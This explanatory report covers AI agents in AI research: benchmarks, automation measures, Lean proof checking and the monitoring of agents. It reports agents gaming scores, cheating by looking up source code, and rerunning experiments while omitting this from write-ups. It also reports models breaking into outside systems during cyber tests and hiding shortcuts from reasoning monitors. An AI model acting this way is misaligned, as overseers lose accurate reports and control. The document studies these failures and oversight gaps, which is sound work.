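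Passing every test is a severe requirement. If an agent had an independent chance $p$ of passing each of 770 tests, its chance of passing them all would be

$$p^{770}$$

That is 46% when $p$ is 99.9%, but only 0.04% when $p$ is 99%. Real tests aren't independent, since one fault can make fifty of them fail, but a program that does nearly everything right could still count as a failure. The easier 95% threshold could count a seriously flawed program as a success. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of features that work, and that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

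Four of the models also ran with internet access and were still told not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges concluded that the three stronger models had cheated on 20–36% of the programs, nearly always by looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on about half of the cases, so the true rate is uncertain. Such lookups make it hard to tell whether an agent designed a program or found an existing one.

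The poor results don't contradict Carlini's success. An attempt with Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 on average and was limited to six hours, while the compiler cost around 5,000 times as much and took two weeks. The agents building the compiler could also see their test results, and Carlini kept improving the tests as they worked. In ProgramBench, the agents had the original program to copy but had to work out for themselves what to compare, and nobody helped when they got stuck.

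The scores are also from May, and stronger models have come out since. John Yang told Snorkel AI that GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task completely. It rebuilt cmatrix, a small program that plays an animation in a text window, using Python instead of the original language.

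## AI systems that help build AI systems

A fixed language model limits how much any scaffold built around it can improve. Agents that help build the next model could get past that limit, and each new model could then help build the one after it. Companies build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and in post-training, it learns to do useful things such as answering questions and using tools. Controlled tests show fairly clearly what agents can do in this work and what people contributed. Company records cover the development of actual models, but few outsiders can check them.

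### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on the chips used for training and had to find a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access.

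On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at similar running times the part that counted achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have copied it from earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance, and the transcripts show they knew this inflated their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Picking the highest-scoring of 80 equally capable agents inflates a score in the same way, but there the researchers at least know how many agents they tried. Anyone using these models for research would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

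GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither model fully solved the task, even though both had probably seen the solution in training, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem.

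The test covered one technique from one paper, and Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with others. They think progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Answering an open question

Unlike Epoch AI's models, the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had no score to raise. They worked on the research questions from two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written those papers graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, money for chips and full access to the web.

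The agents did all the engineering, though people had to fix one bug in the scaffold. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 researchers' collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model, found nothing and concluded that no such signal could work. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half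 of their model budget unspent.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same complaints as the human graders. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them with caveats. A researcher who learned that a paper relied on hand-picked examples would probably have gone back and collected better ones.

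Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant cheating. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments contradicted them. Perhaps they didn't cheat because they had no metric to improve.

The sample is only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred ways of answering the question and knew that an AI had written the work. That could have lowered a score by a point, but it probably didn't turn an acceptance into a rejection, since the agents' own reviewers also opposed accepting the papers. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold failed in much the same way.

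A larger study found a similar weakness. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that worked for 12 weeks, mostly on AI research. People picked broad themes, and each agent chose its own hypothesis and published a study. In a blind comparison with recent papers by people, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. The rigour scores may be too high, because the agents often missed errors in their experimental code when the review covered only the text.

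### Agents that beat the researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much better result on a different kind of problem. A weak model has to teach a stronger one which of two chat replies is better. The teacher makes mistakes that the pupil could learn to avoid, and the aim is to get the pupil past the teacher. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers use this setup as a model of that situation. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains the score, called performance gap recovered (PGR). In symbols:

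$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s$ is the pupil's score after the lessons, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's score, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the pupil's score if it trains on correct answers instead. If the teacher gets 60% of the comparisons right and a pupil trained on correct answers gets 80%, then a pupil that gets 70% after the teacher's lessons has recovered half the gap.

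Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 97% in five more days for about $18,000. In the invented example, those results would mean getting 64.6% and 79.4% of comparisons right, respectively.

The contest was uneven. According to Anthropic, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as two people work in an ordinary week. People had also chosen the problem, written the scoring rule and given each agent a vague direction to start in. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the scoring.

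Anthropic then tested the winning method on other tasks, where it recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems but only 47% on code. The original experiments had used small open models. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic says the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. It also tried only one simple way of evaluating the production model, so the method may have helped more than the score suggests.

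Results from August look more practical. *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, in The Indian Express, reports on agents that each had to correct one fault in a model's behaviour. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and kept what worked. The agents improved scores on all ten benchmarks without making the model worse overall. On average, their best method beat the proposals of experienced researchers within six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. But people had to make the benchmarks, and a higher score only means an agent has corrected the fault if the benchmark measures that fault properly.

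Prime Intellect ran a contest in which agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 81.7% of the gap. It made half of that gain in the first day and needed nearly eight more days for the other half. The agents combined techniques similar to ones already in the literature, and none found a fundamentally new method.

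Anthropic runs a similar test on every model it releases. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system, and the code must still pass the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

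### Why a fixed goal helps so much

A fast, automatic score lets an agent make up for bad ideas by trying a lot of them. If each idea has a chance $p$ of helping, the chance that at least one of $n$ ideas helps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose that 2% of an agent's ideas help, compared with 10% of a researcher's. If a test takes half an hour, the agent can run 48 in a day and has a 62% chance of finding at least one idea that helps. A researcher who tries four ideas a day has a 34% chance. If a test takes a week and each of them runs one, the researcher is five times as likely to succeed. The agent could run many week-long tests at once, but if each test trains a large model, the chips would be expensive.

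The agent can also use the score to decide when its work is good enough and when to give up on an approach. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test got these decisions wrong. An agent with a score needs much less judgement, as long as the score is hard to cheat and measures the right thing.

A lot depends on how much AI research comes with a score like this. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart. In between, people mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic thinks Claude excels at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended questions instead. Even in Anthropic's account, somebody has to decide what to make larger and which results to believe, and Anthropic says people are still better at both.

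Anthropic has tried to measure that judgement. It found 129 moments in research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview won 64%. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the person did badly. At 127 other moments, where the person had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a wrong turn, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would beat the person about 24% of the time overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is more impressive than either figure on its own.

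All of these tests will date quickly, and most used models that newer ones have already overtaken. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How much of the research AI leads

Tests like these leave open how much AI research people actually hand over. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered a way to track this. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI could automate it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the main levels:

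- AL0: AI has no part in the task.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large portions of the task under a person's close direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI identifies the problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution and deploys it with no person involved.

AL1 and AL2 cover more limited help. At AL5, the whole improvement loop runs without people. With the hotel's booking form, nobody would have to notice that foreign guests were leaving.

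In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic produced these figures from its internal records for July, including messages and other documents. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from the records and organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the bottom of the tree. Claude then examined how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

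A second copy of Claude provides little independent check, since it has the same training and could misjudge Claude's contribution in the same way. A human rater who had watched the work might rate a task AL3 because an engineer rescued it twice in unrecorded conversations. The line between AL3 and AL4 also matters, because if many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them over it at once.

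The other difficulty is that tasks differ in importance. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks, and AI leads 99 of them while a person does the remaining one, which is deciding what to build. An index that counted the tasks equally would show 99%, but the project would still stop without that person. The index is better evidence of a change in how people at Anthropic work than of how close they are to being unnecessary. It is fairly convincing evidence of that change, because a mistake that was the same in both months would not produce a rise this large.

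### Code, hours and opinions

According to Anthropic's records, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

One reason to agree came up in the discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about what the eightfold figure means. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and half on other work, such as planning and reading results, and that every piece of code needs the same amount of this other work. Even if writing code took no time, the engineer could only double the number of pieces. An eightfold rise means that this assumption no longer holds. Either engineers now spend less thought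 on each piece of code, agents have taken over some of the thinking, or much of the new code is for jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

Anthropic reports that Claude made 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but presumably nobody would have spent four years making them.

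In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they got about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought hard about the question and because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) considered an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

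OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The figure measures how much researchers use agents but not what they gain from them, because hours an agent spends on a mistake count as much as hours it spends solving a problem. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a model.

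A second report came out in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The jagged frontier". It has better evidence, because it estimates how often agents finish a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work made a large difference. These figures come from OpenAI and from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and some rows are single tasks while others are whole categories:

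| Work | Agents succeeded alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for running finished models | 25% |

Code comes last, even though agents are often said to write nearly all of it. This is probably because an agent can write most of the code for a job and still need a person at some point before the job is done. TechRadar reports that work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

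OpenAI's researchers still value the agents. When OpenAI asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. When it asked separately what share of the team's people they would give up, the median was 40%.

### Whether progress has sped up

Researchers could be working much faster while models improve at the same rate as before. Part of the time between one model and the next goes on people's work, and part goes on waiting for chips to finish training. If people's work takes up a share $h$ of the time and AI makes that work $k$ times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the whole process speeds up by

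$$\frac{1}{(1-h) + h/k}$$

If $h$ is a half and $k$ is 4 (the figure in Anthropic's poll), the overall speedup is 1.6. With the same $h$, it cannot exceed 2, however fast people work. If AI speeds up only coding, and coding takes a fifth of the time, coding four times as fast gives an overall speedup of less than 1.2.

Estimates differ on how large a productivity gain would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that it would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very hard to believe and guesses that working about five times as fast would be enough. According to the same piece, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, apparently puts the figure at around eight times. If five is right, the poll's fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic's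 progress was already close to double speed. The piece's title suggests that the poll probably exaggerated the gain.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a Decrypt article about Google DeepMind's October 2026 report, states that AI wrote most of the company's production code but that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

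A few weeks later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International. Both statements could be true, because improvements to AI get harder to find, and a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep to the old trend. In the growth model with $r = a/d$, the agents would be raising $a$ about as fast as $d$ rose. The statements could also differ because they served different purposes, since one appeared in a formal report and the other in an interview.

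The best public sign that something has sped up comes from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, using its own code as the text. The measure is called the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p_i$ each time, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

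METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss falls as a model gives the correct token a higher probability. A model that always gives it a 1/2 probability has a loss of 0.69, while one that always gives it a 2/3 probability has a loss of 0.41.

That is surprising, because the loss normally falls more and more slowly. If every tenfold increase in computing power cut it by a tenth, it would go from 1 to 0.90, then to 0.81, then to about 0.73. A company would have to do something better, or spend much faster, to reverse this slowdown.

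The loss is a more useful measure than lines of code or hours because it measures what the finished models can do. But it doesn't show who or what caused the improvement. OpenAI's researchers might have found a better method, collected better data or bought more chips, and agents could have helped with any of these. The loss was also measured on code, so training the models on more code would improve it more than it improved their general ability. To find out how much the agents contributed, OpenAI would have to know how fast the same people would have progressed without them.

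### Checking what companies report

Nearly all of these records come from companies that sell the models they describe. A company that seems close to automating research looks like a good investment, and saying that its AI writes most of its code helps it sell that AI. In 2025, OpenAI set itself the target of having an "automated research intern", a term it defined itself, by September 2026. On 6 September it reported that it had met the target, based on its own measurements.

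Kirgis and colleagues noticed another example. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document it published about the model doesn't mention this help.

Companies can also have reasons to report a smaller speed-up. Google has set thresholds for AI that automates or speeds up AI research, and FutureSearch notes that the published details of Gemini 4 Argon list both as not reached. A company that reported a large speed-up would find it harder to claim that its AI had not reached such thresholds. Google's October report may well be accurate, and it is more modest than an advertisement would be, but that modesty doesn't make it neutral.

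Outside inspection helps, though the public may not see much of the evidence. In October 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic's information when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose this and to share its main conclusions about risk. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who could see it were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can monitor figures such as the automation index.

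The increases in AI-written code and in the tasks agents finish are too large, and appear at too many companies, to be mere advertising. The claims about overall speed are much weaker, because a company can count code and hours but has to guess how the year would have gone without the agents.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development considerably. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and that speedup is the hardest quantity to measure. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

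FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one of its thresholds before the end of 2027. Whether Google does so depends on what it chooses to report as well as what its models can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about something broader, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. AI could automate AI research long before it outperforms 90% of lawyers, so 2027 for automated research and 2050 for the broader milestone could both be right. But people who expect automated research in 2027 usually expect it to bring the broader milestone soon afterwards, and the panel evidently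 doesn't. The institute polled the panel in April and May, before Anthropic published its index and OpenAI published its loss.

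## Whether machines can check machines, and where a person must approve

Software can run the whole improvement loop alone only if a machine can also decide which changes are good. Machines come closest to this in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. The communities behind the checking software certified it as correct the next day.

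### How a proof checker works

The code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of logical rules. This is much easier than finding the proof. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but it's quick to confirm that 83 × 97 works. A checker can therefore be far simpler than the model whose work it checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that the two are very different kinds of program. A language model is statistical, while the kernel applies its rules literally, so there is little reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

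The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, already contained it, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
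4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* describes further tests by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who compiled all 175,187 files. One independent checker took about 28 minutes to accept the proof, and another took just over three minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard assumptions, so it did not assume the Riemann hypothesis in order to prove it. The certificate doesn't depend on anyone having followed the argument, and Alpöge admits to not fully understanding some of the methods in the proof.

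Checkers can have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug that let false proofs through. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a bug report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single false proof could have exploited both, according to release notes from Lean (2026).

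By September, AI systems looking for weaknesses had found three more such flaws in the kernel, and Lean's developers had fixed them. Flaws like these are a good reason to run several checkers. Lean hosts a site where anyone can submit one, because a disagreement between two checkers reveals bugs that neither would expose alone. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if all of them had failed on it, including the two with proofs of their own.

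### Whether the statement says what people meant

A proof checker can't tell whether the statement it checks is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, it states that

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. Nobody could prove this one, however. A badly worded statement is more dangerous when it is true for a worthless reason, because it can be proved. For example, a programmer could easily prove that the hotel's software gives a sea view to every party of fewer than zero guests, since no such party exists.

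The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already written and vetted the statement. Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have exposed a faulty definition. Other problems need far more preparation. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes over 10,000 lines just to state. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important definitions.

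Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume so.

The written explanation can also differ from the proof that passed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that

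$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{for } x \geq -1$$

The proof factorised the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This is wrong, since at $x=0$ it gives −1 and the original gives 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the code passed. The theorem is true, but the user's proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In one case, the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that requires five. They say the code can't be used to confirm that the paper is correct, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics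 does not add up*. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to learn from the paper or build on one of its intermediate results.

Good tools can reduce how much a person has to read. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links every condition in a Lean theorem to the phrase in the paper that it came from, and marks conditions that the paper did not state explicitly. An author can then confirm the statement one assumption at a time without reading the proof. The system proved all 12 results in one paper as printed, and in another it proved 20 of 29 and refuted two.

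Programmers can use the same method on software. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate cryptographic code into Lean, take a precise description of what it should compute from an existing library, and have AI systems prove that the two agree. The kernel checks every proof, so it catches any mistake by the AI, but it could miss a mistake in the translation or the description. Amazon takes a slightly different approach with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean, Amazon proves security properties of a model of Cedar and then tests whether the real code behaves like the model.

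The same could be done for parts of the hotel's software, for instance by proving that it never gives one room to two parties on the same night. But many hotels take more bookings than they have rooms, because some guests never turn up. The manager would have to decide whether double booking was a fault before anyone could prove that the software never did it.

### Review by language models

Most software changes don't come with a proof of correctness, so companies increasingly have a language model read them. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks every change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. The company looked back at incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something. But the figure doesn't account for false alarms, which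 matter because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all the bugs.

Anthropic also has Claude judge how often Claude succeeds, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. As with Anthropic's automation index, the rise is more convincing than the figure itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

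In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models scoring summaries of news articles tended to prefer their own to those written by other models or people. When the researchers trained models to get better at recognising their own writing, the preference grew stronger.

Using a different company's model may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

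A larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

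These studies used older models and tested quiz answers and summaries more than code. If errors become more alike as models improve, newer models may share more errors than the ones tested.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

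If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, 10% × 10%, or 1%, of faults get past both. If the second reviewer instead misses 60% of the faults that the first missed, the share is 10% × 60%, or 6%. Out of 1,000 faults, that is 60 instead of 10.

A company that tested each reviewer separately would not notice the difference. In the second case, the second reviewer misses 60 of the 100 faults that got past the first and 40 of the 900 that the first caught, so it still misses 100 out of 1,000. To detect the problem, the company has to compare which faults each reviewer missed.

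It follows that a worse reviewer can be the better choice:

| Second reviewer | Misses alone, of 1,000 faults | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the first, with independent mistakes | 100 | 10 |
| As good as the first, with similar mistakes | 100 | 60 |
| Much worse, with independent mistakes | 300 | 30 |

On its own, the much worse reviewer lets through three times as many faults, but pairing it with the first reviewer halves the number that get past both. This is a reason to combine a language model with ordinary tests, a proof checker where possible, or a person, rather than only with another language model. A person's review isn't automatically independent either, because someone who reads the model's verdict first may look only where the model looked.

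### Watching 30,000 agents

Reviewing finished code does not catch what an agent does while it works, such as deleting a file or contacting an outside system. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agent could carry it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

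A second system reads the transcripts of agents' work afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious reached people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in 1,000, which would mean 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. By that estimate, people saw about one in every one to two million.

That ratio isn't alarming in itself, since nobody needs to read millions of records of agents fixing typing errors. The important figure is how many serious cases the machines let through, and the blocking rate can't show that. The 21,000 blocks could include almost every harmful action, or they could be 6,000 of 12,000 harmful actions plus 15,000 false alarms.

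Reading a random sample of the actions the monitor passed would help only if harmful ones were fairly common. If one in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about 90% of the time. Companies can learn more by giving the monitor actions they already know are harmful and counting how many it catches, though the result may not apply to real harmful actions if the test cases don't resemble them.

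Outsiders have closely examined these safeguards once. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that were left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also unsure whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, monitoring will have to improve as fast as the models do.

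A monitor also has to cover the right records. Claude models broke into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests, after a setup mistake connected the models to the internet. Anthropic reports that an early search for such cases missed one set of transcripts, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained an incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could carry out a search of that size.

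In another case, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic from the contractors who chat with Anthropic's models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting also turned off logging, so there was no record of flagged conversations to review. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. An empty log can mean that a filter is off or that it had nothing to catch, so a company has to test the filter now and then to know that it works.

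### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. This is very useful for catching shortcuts, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault, because the model will often describe what it is doing. A company might be tempted to train the model to stop describing its shortcuts.

Google's October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the training had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

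The result resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score, which an agent got by removing the markers the checker looked for. In both cases, the objective rewarded the absence of evidence of a problem. A written admission is useful to a monitor only if training doesn't act on it. This is difficult for self-building software because an improvement loop optimizes every measurement it includes, so people have to keep some measurements out of it.

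In Google's tests designed to elicit sabotage, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### How well people review

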